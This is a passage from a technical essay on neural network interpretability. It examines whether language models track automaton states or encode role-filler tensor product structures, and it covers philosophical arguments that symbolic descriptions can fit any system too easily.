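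The neurons are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In the last layer, the model is about to write the name of the state, so neurons that sort inputs by next word will also sort them by state. Their experiment with falsified states is stronger evidence. When they falsified the latest written state, accuracy fell to 1.7 per cent, but falsifying earlier states made almost no difference. An automaton would behave the same way, because it keeps only its current state, and in these tasks a false state always leads to a false successor. But a merely confused model would also score close to zero, so it would be useful to know how often the model wrote the state that correctly follows from the false one.

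The models match an automaton only within limits. After training on texts that contained false states, the model still gave the right next state 89.6 per cent of the time when the previous one was wrong, apparently by recovering the true previous state from its own earlier activations. Models trained on sequences of up to 20 steps were right on 99 per cent of 20-step sequences, 87 per cent of 22-step sequences and no 30-step sequences. An automaton has no such length limit, and an LSTM made no mistakes at any of these lengths.

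A pretrained transformer tracks state less accurately when the state is shown less often. Siems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on the Python sessions described earlier, each 64 commands long. Its accuracy dropped quickly as the gap between printed values grew from one command to four.

### Two histories, one state

Researchers can also test for states without looking inside a model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in automata theory. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different states must differ in at least one. In the agreement machine from earlier, "the keys" and "the keys to the cabinet" both lead to "plural", so a model that accepted "are" after the first but not the second would treat one state as two.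 "The key" leads to a different state, so a model should accept "is" after it but not after the other two.

Testing a single next step is often not enough to reveal whether a model tracks the state. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet over 99 per cent of its moves are legal. The missing record would show only in a continuation long enough to fill a column.

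They trained transformers from scratch on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. Compression measures how far the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. Distinction measures how many of the continuations that are valid from only one of two states the model gets right.

| Rides used for training | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides with 75% random detours |
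|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with varied distances | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Every model was nearly perfect at choosing the next turn, but even the best failed the compression test for half of the states. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by that model's rides, and it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets.

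They also gave existing language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. A compression test checked whether a model allows the same further clues after any two sets of clues that leave the same seatings open. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on this test. The highest score was 0.53, for the largest Qwen 1.5 model, although the paper's text contradicts its table by putting the maximum at 40 per cent. All of these models are now old, and later work has mostly returned to the taxi example.

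Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that the 2024 models had not trained long enough to converge. After six passes through the random walks instead of one, a standard transformer scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85 per cent of rides with random detours. They also trained a transformer to predict its own next hidden state from the current one and the next token, which rewards it for keeping a compact running record. This model scored 0.71 and completed 95 per cent. But another model, trained to predict several tokens ahead, scored only 0.32 and still completed 87 per cent, so a low compression score is a poor predictor of trouble with detours.

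*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a different kind of failure in models trained on the board game Othello. Their preferred moves were legal about 90 per cent of the time, but after a little further training on a new task with arbitrary outputs, their answers didn't follow the state of the board. A model can evidently use a state for one task without having it available for others.

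### A map inside the taxi model

Vafa and colleagues inferred that the map was incoherent because the directions were. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also changed the position recorded in the activations to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model then took the turn that led from there to the destination in at least one ride.

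Another of their experiments comes close to testing an automaton's transitions. They added the vector for one intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's vector grew most afterwards. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

The model also carries its position forward. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the positions recorded at earlier steps damaged its record of its current position, but erasing the earlier moves did not. The model reads several earlier positions at once. It can't work strictly one move at a time on long rides, because passing information from one token to the next takes at least one layer, and the model has 48 layers for rides of up to 99 moves.

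Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to overlap among the vectors for more than 4,500 intersections, which are crowded into a small part of the space. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens and a wrong one can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the taxi's real position. Most such errors don't lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors. Strengthening the true signal removed much of the probability of an illegal turn.

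They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations after both routes gave the same, correct intersection. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. So the score depended heavily on how hard the rest of the ride was, and failing the test didn't mean the model had mistaken one intersection for two. This answers the criticism only for the random-walk model. The models trained on shortest paths also failed the distinction test, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4 in this way.

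### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A machine with only two states can add two numbers by working from right to left and remembering whether to carry a 1. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do simple arithmetic with many neurons that each respond to some pattern in the numbers and favour answers that fit it, rather than with a single algorithm. For 47 + 25, for example, one neuron might favour answers in the seventies and another answers ending in 2, which together pick out 72.

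As with the boxes, later work on longer calculations also did not find the steps a person would write down. Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues, which found that models don't compute the intermediate answers when they solve multi-step arithmetic problems.

A model can use both partial rules and an orderly procedure, as Li's models with the parity shortcut do. Sums with long carries are a good way to distinguish them. Adding 1 to a number made of twenty 9s is no harder for the two-state machine than any other sum of that length, but rules about ranges and last digits help little with the middle digits.

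### An ideal or only a description

An automaton may be an ideal that the network approximates, with some noise and over a limited range, as the taxi model suggests. Or it may only describe the right answers, with nothing inside the network corresponding to its states, as the box models suggest. Li's shuffling models fall in between, because they compute the final state but through vectors that mostly record combined moves.

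Mistakes alone don't show which of the two readings is right. A network that approximates an automaton should sometimes enter a wrong state and then continue correctly from there, as the taxi model does. But an automaton whose "remove" rule ignores the box would make the same mistakes that the box models make with hats and pills, even though the probes found no running record of the boxes that could serve as the automaton's state.

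To test whether a model records the automaton's state, a researcher could swap the supposed record between two histories and let the model read several more steps. If the record does encode the state, the model's later answers to any question should fit the swapped-in state. A swap between two histories that lead to the same state should change nothing. This test applies Vafa's rule to activations instead of outputs. If no such swap works, and the answers change only when the researcher alters the earlier words or moves, the automaton's state has no counterpart at that point in the network.

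*A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) also requires that an action change the activations in a lawful way, so that an action followed by its inverse leads back to the start. It tests this in models that learn small worlds with 120 or 121 states.

Even a successful swap might not reveal separate states like those of an automaton, which is either in a given state or not. X found no support for literally discrete states in the small transformers described earlier, and suggested that a smoother representation was more likely. The taxi model's record is also graded, since its strength varies with the length of the ride and the distance to the destination.

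For the largest commercial models, the evidence is mostly behavioural, such as their scores in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. On the same benchmark, wording strongly affected the performance of smaller pretrained models. Some were nearly perfect on the easiest level in one format but close to chance when the same updates appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells. The automaton is identical in both formats, so what those models had learned was tied to the wording as well as to the states.

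## Replacing a network's vectors with role and filler structures

An automaton describes how a state changes from one symbol to the next. The other main candidate for an intermediate level describes what a single vector contains, as a set of elements in positions. Smolensky calls the elements fillers and the positions roles. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words, and their roles are subject, verb and object. ("Filler" has a different meaning here than in filler-gap sentences.)

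A description in terms of roles and fillers allows an unusually direct test. If the description is right, a network should behave as before when its vectors are replaced with ones computed from the fillers and roles alone. McCoy and colleagues tried this on networks ranging from small ones that copy lists to large language models.

### Binding a word to its position

Plain addition gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same sum, so a network needs some other way to record which word goes with which position. Cognitive scientists call this general difficulty the binding problem, usually when discussing the brain.

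Giving every combination its own vector, such as one for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", would make the two sums differ. But 50,000 words in 20 positions would require a million vectors, and learning the vector for "cats as subject" would teach a network nothing about "cats as object".

A tensor product representation needs only one vector per word and one per role, 50,020 in all. The tensor product of a filler and a role is a table containing the product of each entry in the filler's vector with each entry in the role's vector. The representation of a sentence is the sum of the tables for all its filler and role pairs.

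Suppose that "cats" is [3, 1], "dogs" is [1, 4], the subject role is [1, 0] and the object role is [1, 1]. Leaving out "chase", which is the same in both sentences, the sums are

```
                   cats, subject    dogs, object
cats chase dogs:       [3 0]      +     [1 1]      =   [4 1]
                       [1 0]            [4 4]          [5 4]

                   dogs, subject    cats, object
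dogs chase cats:       [1 0]      +     [3 3]      =   [4 3]
                       [4 0]            [1 1]          [5 1]
```

Plain addition would have given [4, 5] for both.

Taking the dot product of each row of the sum with an "unbinding" vector, here [1, −1], recovers the subject. This vector's dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, so it keeps the subject's filler and cancels the object's. For "cats chase dogs", the rows give 4 − 1 = 3 and 5 − 4 = 1, the vector for "cats". For "dogs chase cats", they give 4 − 3 = 1 and 5 − 1 = 4, the vector for "dogs". The unbinding vector for the object is [0, 1], which selects the second column.

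Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors with two entries allow only two such roles, so adding a verb role would require at least three entries. With more roles than entries, unbinding may still come close enough to identify the right word.

A network's vector is a list and not a table, and its axes need not match anyone's choice of entries. McCoy and colleagues therefore add a final step:

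vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f and r are the filler and role vectors, and ⊗ is the tensor product. W stretches and rotates the space, and b shifts it, as in the earlier example with pairs of letters. W can also change the number of entries in the vectors.

### Putting a formula in the network's place

The method, now called DISCOVER, goes back to *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). Dunbar, whose reply to Pater came up earlier, co-wrote that paper.

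Take a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the list into one vector of 64 numbers. Its second half, the decoder, writes out the reversed list from that vector alone. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that gives every letter in a list a role.
2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's vectors for the 50,000 training lists. The network's own weights stay fixed.
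3. For each list in a separate test set, compute a vector from the formula and give it to the decoder in place of the encoder's vector.
4. Count how often the decoder writes the entire reversed list correctly.

The encoder plays no part in the last two steps, so a high score means that the formula supplies everything the decoder needs.

The formula may not reproduce a network's vectors, because it is much less flexible than a network. For instance, if roles are positions counted from the left, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists break this rule.

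McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | second | 6 |
| From the right | third from last | 6 |
| Two-directional | one letter before it, two after it | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

People may use the two-directional scheme when they spell. Smolensky cites patients with brain damage who, when spelling a series of words, insert letters from earlier words. The inserted letters tend to keep their positions relative to both ends of the word.

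For the network that reverses lists, the two-directional formula scored at least 99.98 per cent in each of ten training runs. Counting from the right did nearly as well, and counting from the left did badly, as one might expect for reversal.

McCoy and colleagues then extended the test to three tasks, copying, reversing and interleaving (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z), and four architectures: multilayer perceptrons, GRUs, standard transformers and "bottleneck" transformers. They included the bottleneck transformer, whose decoder sees only the first vector, because each of a standard transformer's vectors may only need to represent one letter. The two-directional formula averaged above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and architecture, and 0.973 for the bottleneck transformer that reverses lists.

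A scheme with more roles has more numbers to adjust, which could improve its fit whatever the network does, but this doesn't fully explain the scores. The neighbours scheme did worse than the two-directional one in every combination, despite having about 35 times as many roles. The two one-way schemes have the same number of roles, yet their scores often differed widely. The bag-of-words scheme, which ignores order, failed on all three tasks, but it fitted reasonably well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the input order doesn't matter.

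### What a full stop records

In a language model that reads from left to right, the full stop is the first token whose vector can reflect the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues studied this vector at five layers in seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. The full stops followed lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", and complex sentences with adjectives, passives and extra clauses.

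A language model has no separate decoder for this vector, so they trained a small transformer to reconstruct the sentence from it. Counting only word-perfect answers, the decoder reproduced every simple sentence, typically over 85 per cent of the lists, and over half of the complex sentences. They then gave it vectors from the formula, which they had fitted separately.

The formula scored 100 per cent on simple sentences when the roles were subject, verb and object. On lists, two-directional roles did about as well as the real vectors. A scheme that used the preceding word as the role did much worse, even though it had 301 roles and the two-directional scheme had 12.

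The simple sentences can't show whether the roles are grammatical, because the subject is always the second word. In the complex sentences, a word's position doesn't determine its grammatical role, and two-directional roles clearly beat roles taken from the dependency tree. This is the least welcome result for anyone who hopes to match a grammar with a network. The decoder might have caused it, since it had to write the words in order, so the researchers trained new decoders to write out parse trees. Two-directional roles still did best. The researchers conclude that the vectors at full stops mainly encode word order, and suggest that the new decoders may have learned to do the parsing themselves.

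The vectors for other tokens may encode more syntax, as the work on structural probes suggests. It is also unclear whether the language models use the information in their full-stop vectors, because the decoder that read those vectors was not part of any of the models.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues tested whether a language model itself can work with the formula's vectors, using GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and converting sentences into the passive, the present tense or a yes/no question. With its own vectors, the model got 76 per cent of the syllogisms right and at least 94 per cent on every other task.

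They replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers for the whole input except the instructions and worked examples, which were the same every time. The model then wrote its answer from the substitutes. The experiments took a little over 3,000 hours of GPU time, so they covered only one model.

Some role schemes treated each token's vector as representing only that token, while others treated it as representing all the tokens so far. Some roles were positions counted from both ends of the sequence, while others were specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list x".

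The scheme that did best used task-specific roles and assumed that each vector records all the tokens so far. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" is a sum of five role-filler pairs, one for each word in the sentence. The role of "spy" combines the word's own position with the position of the vector that records it, so it is roughly "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun" in the vector for "poet" and "subject noun, as recorded at the verb" in the vector for "helped".

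The model lost very little accuracy with this scheme, at most 2.36 percentage points (in arithmetic). The schemes that limited each vector to its own token did worse, so the model's vectors seem to combine several pairs. Two-directional roles also did worse, but only slightly in the three sentence tasks. The best scheme had more roles than the two-directional one in five of the six tasks, but in syllogisms it did better with fewer (1,772 against 1,956).

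### Editing one pair

Because the formula is a sum, one can take out one pair and put in another. This technique, constituent surgery, dates from 2020, when Paul Soulos, McCoy and colleagues used it on recurrent networks. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", one computes

new vector = old vector − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

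Unlike an interchange intervention, the edit copies nothing from a run on another sentence, since both terms come from the formula.

In GPT-OSS, an edit has to reach every vector that should contain the pair. To replace "spy" with "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues changed the vectors for "spy", for the three words after it and for the full stop, at every layer. They tried 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, with 100 examples of each. On average, the model gave the answer that fitted the edited input 90.3 per cent of the time. These are some of the results:

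| Edit | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Change a number, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to 8 | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2 |

The relative clauses are a good test because the model was converting the sentences to the present tense. In a sentence like "The pilots advised the tutor who helped the nurse", "helped" should become "helps". If the clause moves to "the pilots", "helped" should become "help". The edit specifies only where the words belong, so the model has to determine from the new structure whether the verb should be singular or plural.

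The researchers also tried editing only the vectors of the words being changed or moved, without editing those of later tokens. This worked almost as well for replacing a word, but substantially worse for moving one. So in GPT-OSS, information about which word occurred is mostly in that word's own vector, while information about structure is spread over the vectors of many tokens.

Since two-directional roles had done nearly as well in the sentence tasks, the edits might only have changed the words' places in the linear order. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as these:

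- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes the word from fifth to eighth place. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the object, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase attached to the object. If only linear order mattered, the edit made for one sentence should work on the other. With prepositional phrases, edits made for the sentence's own structure succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time, and edits swapped in from the other structure succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time. The contrast was weaker with relative clauses, where one kind of swapped edit worked 61 per cent of the time. The edits are therefore sensitive to grammatical structure, but linear order may still play some part.

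### Pairs missing from the fit

If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the formula can give every pair its own independent vector, which makes the term "binding" meaningless. Successful edits don't rule this out, because one could make the same edits by subtracting an arbitrary vector for "polite as object adjective" and adding an unrelated one for "polite as subject adjective".

McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the formula without certain pairs. For instance, no list used in the fitting had C in third place. They didn't retrain the networks, which had seen lists with C in third place. If a network treats its pairs systematically, the vectors fitted for C and for third place on other lists should combine correctly when C comes third.

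Some successes could be luck. Suppose that in the list A M C D Q W, the pairs for A, C and D are missing from the fit. The familiar pairs are enough to place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters for three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill them, so a guess is right one time in six. With n missing pairs the chance is 1/n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so with four missing pairs it is 1 in 24.

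As the number of missing pairs grew, the small networks averaged well above this baseline in all twelve combinations except the standard transformer that interleaves letters. The vectors at full stops passed in all seven language models, except at the first layer in some cases. GPT-OSS passed on every task except arithmetic.

The formula clearly failed on arithmetic. In the runs used to tune the method, with two missing pairs, it scored 43 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while it scored 94 per cent or more on the other five tasks. GPT-OSS may store each number and position as a unit, or there may be too few digits for the fit to pick up how a position changes a number's vector. Yet changing a number by constituent surgery worked about 98 per cent of the time, so successful edits are not evidence of systematic binding.

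A control experiment supports the logic of the test. McCoy and colleagues built two encoders with known structure. One used tensor products, and the other assigned an unrelated random vector to each role-filler pair. The formula fitted both encoders well on pairs used to fit it, but on pairs left out of the fitting, it worked only for the tensor product encoder and failed completely for the other.

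At full stops, the good results depended on a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. In three language models, with five missing pairs, the score was 0 without the penalty and 86 to 90 per cent with it. The penalty acts on the formula, not the language model, so it can't create regularity that the model's vectors lack. But the difference in scores suggests that the ordinary fits, which had no penalty, partly consisted of separate vectors for separate pairs.

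A network that passes the test may still mishandle combinations that were absent from its own training. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may arrange all the pairs from its training in a regular way and still have no good vector for a new pair.

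### What the researcher supplies

The researcher chooses the roles, and the formula can't show that a simpler choice would have failed. A two-directional scheme includes positions from the left, so it can fit a network that only counts from the left. To identify the scheme a network uses, one would have to remove parts of a successful scheme until any further removal lowered its score. McCoy and colleagues didn't attempt this, because they wanted to show that some role and filler structure fits. They chose the roles themselves to separate the question of how a network represents features from which features it represents. Soulos and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a version of the method can find roles by itself.

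For GPT-OSS, the researchers wrote a parser for each task to identify the subject noun for the formula. A good fit therefore shows that the model's vectors vary with the parse, but not how the model arrives at one. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow. They also don't claim that networks compute tensor products. With a suitable W, the formula covers all the major proposals for binding by multiplication, so a good fit doesn't distinguish between them.

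A set of roles and fillers also lacks an automaton's rule for the next step. In "the keys that the man holds are", it can record after "man" that the outer subject is plural and the inner one singular, but it doesn't specify that "holds" resolves agreement for the inner subject and not the outer one. The two descriptions could be combined, with roles and fillers making up the state and a separate rule updating it.

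These experiments also don't test recursion, which distinguishes trees from lists. In the schemes for GPT-OSS, "subject" and "subject inside a relative clause" are separate labels with separately fitted vectors. Smolensky instead builds every position in a tree from two basic roles, left branch and right branch. The role "left branch of the right branch" is the tensor product of the two. This captures what positions have in common, but the vectors grow quickly with depth. If the basic roles have two entries each, the length doubles at each level and reaches 1,024 entries ten levels down, which equals the number of states an automaton needs for ten pending subjects. A network with a few thousand numbers per vector could hold deep trees only in compressed form, and these experiments don't show that it uses this scheme.

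### One formula behind several methods

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows that several methods for studying networks follow from the same formula. For example, a linear probe for the subject amounts to unbinding. One undoes W and b, applies the subject's unbinding vector, and compares the result with the vector for each word. These steps are all linear, so they can be combined into a single matrix, as in a linear probe.

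They fitted the formula to sentences like "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects, and calculated probes from it without further training. For Qwen3-8B, the calculated probe identified the right subject 99.7 per cent of the time and an ordinary trained probe 99.9 per cent. For ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, the figures were 89.6 and 99.3. Unlike separately trained probes, the calculated subject and object probes use the same vector for "linguist", so success with both suggests that the network represents the word similarly in both positions.

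Swaps between sentences gave a similar result. Zhang and McCoy calculated the difference between the two sentences from the formula instead of running the model on the second sentence. In three language models, the calculated swaps had almost exactly the same effects as real ones across layers and tokens (correlations of 0.9998 or higher).

Their small networks also show that a linear probe can fail to recover all the information a network uses. In a GRU that reverses lists of six numbers, a trained probe for the first number was right only 58.7 per cent of the time, and the probe calculated from the formula did no better. But the GRU's decoder wrote 99.96 per cent of the lists correctly when given the formula's vectors, so those vectors must contain the first number in a form the decoder can use. One likely reason the probes did poorly is that W compresses a table of 4,096 numbers into 256,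 which a single matrix may be unable to undo.

The formula accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation in vectors from models designed to represent whole sentences, but only 64 to 74 per cent at the full stops of the three language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because the language models were not trained to represent sentences in those vectors. The unexplained 26 to 36 per cent could be irrelevant or essential, since the small networks with an easy and a hard feature showed that the amount of variation is a poor guide to importance.

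A probe doesn't need to account for that remainder. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), by Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, reads role and filler information out of transformers with probes, which can succeed even if that information is a small part of each vector. DISCOVER tries to rebuild the whole vector, which is harder, and any part it fails to rebuild is visible.

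### Better than the real vectors

In one experiment, the formula's vectors worked better than the model's real ones. The decoder trained on vectors at full stops in GPT-OSS's middle layer reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences from the real vectors and 96 per cent from the formula's, which it had never seen in training.

McCoy and colleagues argue that the real vectors have an imperfect role and filler structure. The decoder learns to rely on this structure and makes errors because of the imperfections, whereas the formula provides the same structure without them. They take this as evidence for limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbol systems without being exact ones.

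The comparison shows that the model's own vectors depart from the formula in ways that hurt this decoder, and part of the gap may simply reflect lost information about some words. The formula starts from the correct words in the correct positions, so it adds the full contribution of an adjective early in a long sentence even if the model's vector retains only a faint trace of it.

McCoy and colleagues also cite the 90.3 per cent average for edits to GPT-OSS, since an exact symbol system should respond correctly to every edit. But choosing slightly wrong roles would also lower the average, even if the network were an exact symbol system of another kind. The result is evidence against the view that symbols play no part in the network's workings, but much weaker evidence on whether the network is an approximate symbol system or an exact one that the researchers have described imperfectly.

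The departures from the formula might even help a network combine strict structure with the statistical guesswork that ordinary language requires, as McCoy and colleagues suggest. Their tasks are poorly suited to testing this, because a short symbolic program could do every one of them perfectly. A better test would use sentences whose interpretation depends on what is likely as well as on grammar, and check whether the model performs worse with the formula's vectors than with its own.

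## Proofs that a symbolic description can fit too easily

McCoy and colleagues had to choose roles before fitting a formula to a network, and anyone who builds an automaton from hidden states must decide which vectors count as the same state. If such choices are free enough, the fit may come from the choices rather than the network. Philosophers raised this worry about physical systems in general long before anyone proved a version of it for neural networks.

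### An automaton in a rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that one can read any finite automaton into any open physical system. Take a rock on a windowsill and the parity machine reading 1101. Light and heat keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states over five successive seconds p₀ to p₄:

| Rock | Parity machine |
|---|---|
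| p₀ | even (start) |
| p₁ | odd |
| p₂ | even |
| p₃ | even |
| p₄ | odd |

If "even" means "p₀, p₂ or p₃" and "odd" means "p₁ or p₄", the rock goes through the machine's states in the right order. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1990, claiming that the wall behind him must be running the word processor WordStar, if one could pick out the right parts of it.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the rock matches only the transitions that happened to occur. If the second symbol had been 0, the machine would have stayed in "odd", but the two definitions don't specify what the rock would have done. A real implementation must get such transitions right as well. But Chalmers saw that a rock with a clock and a dial attached would meet this requirement for any automaton without inputs, because the clock provides a new physical state at every moment and the dial provides a new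 series of them for every starting state. So he also required the parts to match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes this proposal as treating the automaton's state as a list of values and requiring the causal relations among the system's parts to mirror the automaton's transitions.

### Two regions or three

Putnam's argument concerns which automaton a system carries out. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, argued that even the class of machine depends partly on the observer. They considered a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks its position at regular intervals and writes down r if it is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. A second observer divides the circle into three equal regions, r, c and l. If the point moves 36 degrees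 between checks, one full turn might look like this:

```
two regions:    r r r r r l l l l l
three regions:  r r r r c c c l l l
```

Kolen and Pollack call each full turn a sentence. At 12 degrees per check, the first observer would write fifteen of each letter per sentence, and the second would write ten of each. The point spends equal time in equal regions, so the numbers of r's and l's in a sentence never differ by more than one. Checking these counts takes a stack, so the first observer's language is context-free. The second observer's language is close to aⁿbⁿcⁿ and therefore context-sensitive.

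A point at one fixed speed produces only a few different sentences, and any finite set of sentences is a regular language. The higher classes appear only when Kolen and Pollack pool many points with different speeds, or let a single point's speed drift chaotically. The class also depends on how the sequence is divided into sentences. If the first observer cuts it into pieces of the form r…l…r…, that observer's language also becomes context-sensitive.

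Kolen and Pollack deny that the point's speed and angle together act as a stack, because a machine can add symbols to a stack and remove them at will, which the rotating point can't do. They conclude that computational complexity is not an intrinsic property of a physical system, and that the hierarchy of languages and automata is irrelevant to explaining such systems, including brains.

The second conclusion is too strong, because the two observers don't contradict each other. If the second one stopped distinguishing c from l, the sentence above would have four r's and six l's, roughly one to two, and a stack could check that ratio. Both descriptions depend on the same physical fact about equal angles and equal times. The example does show that one can't infer a stack, or any other mechanism, from the class of a recorded sequence.

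This matters for automata extracted from networks, though the observer has less choice with a network that reads strings than with a rotating point. The strings come with their own symbols, and the network accepts or rejects them. A machine extracted with L* depends only on those answers, not on how anyone divides up the hidden states. A machine built from clusters of hidden states depends more on the observer's choices. For example, Merrill's small recurrent network for aⁿbⁿc stored its count in tiny differences between values, so an observer would find a counter by measuring them finely but a finite automaton by rounding them off.

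Such regions count as an automaton's states only if, for each symbol, every vector in a region moves to the same next region. The halves of the circle fail this test because some positions in r lead to r and others lead to l.

*Invariants for Neural Automata* (2023), by Jone Uria-Albizuri and colleagues, deals with a different choice, the numerical code given to each symbol. In the machines they study, these codes turn a whole string into one number. With 0 for a and 1 for b, "abba" becomes the binary fraction 0.0110, or 0.375. Exchanging the codes changes the number to 0.5625, but the first and last symbols still match. Uria-Albizuri and colleagues prove that only quantities that depend on such patterns of equality stay the same under every recoding, and that the network's average activation does not. Their result guards against mistaking an accident of coding for a property of the machine.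 It doesn't answer Kolen and Pollack, because it takes the symbols as given, whereas in their argument the observer chooses them.

### Any algorithm in any network

Interchange interventions seemed to meet Chalmers's demand, because they test transitions that did not occur in the original run. But the result also depends on the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs the task. They make five assumptions:

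1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one place to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

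The toy network for "the key(s) to the cabinet(s)" shows how the proof works. It holds two numbers and chooses "are" if their sum is positive. A perverse algorithm for the same task first checks whether the nouns are both singular or both plural. If they are, it gives the verb the same grammatical number as "cabinet", and otherwise it gives the verb the opposite one. This algorithm always produces the right verb, but the toy network doesn't work this way.

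Now let the map assign each phrase a number and write it twice:

| Phrase | Network's vector | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| the key to the cabinet | [−2, 0] | [1, 1] |
| the keys to the cabinet | [0, 2] | [2, 2] |
| the key to the cabinets | [0, −2] | [3, 3] |
| the keys to the cabinets | [2, 0] | [4, 4] |

We can let the first entry stand for the variable "same number", with 1 and 4 meaning "yes" and 2 and 3 meaning "no". If "the key to the cabinet" is the base and "the key to the cabinets" is the source, swapping the first entry turns [1, 1] into [3, 1]. The algorithm now has "no" for "same number" and a singular "cabinet", so it predicts "are". To see what the network does, we have to map [3, 1] back to a vector in the network's own space. No phrase produces [3, 1], so the map can send it to any unused vector. Sending it to [0, 3] makes the sum positive, and the network chooses "are".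 The map can send each of the other eleven mixed pairs to its own vector that makes the network agree with the algorithm, so all 16 swaps succeed.

The general proof does the same for infinitely many inputs. Since there are more real numbers than inputs, each entry can identify the whole input. After a swap, the entries together still determine the output the algorithm would give, and the third assumption guarantees that infinitely many vectors lead to that output. The proof goes through the network layer by layer and uses the spare entries to record earlier variables.

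The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, because some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice. Geiger and colleagues read the theorem as an even stronger version of Putnam's argument. These maps also get right the transitions that did not occur, where the mapping for Putnam's rock failed.

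### Untrained models that pass

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They compared maps that leave the activations unchanged, linear maps like those in distributed alignment search, and non-linear maps made of small reversible neural networks.

The first experiment used a three-layer network for the earlier task of comparing two pairs of items. With linear maps, the fit to the obvious algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables were in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy even in a network with random weights.

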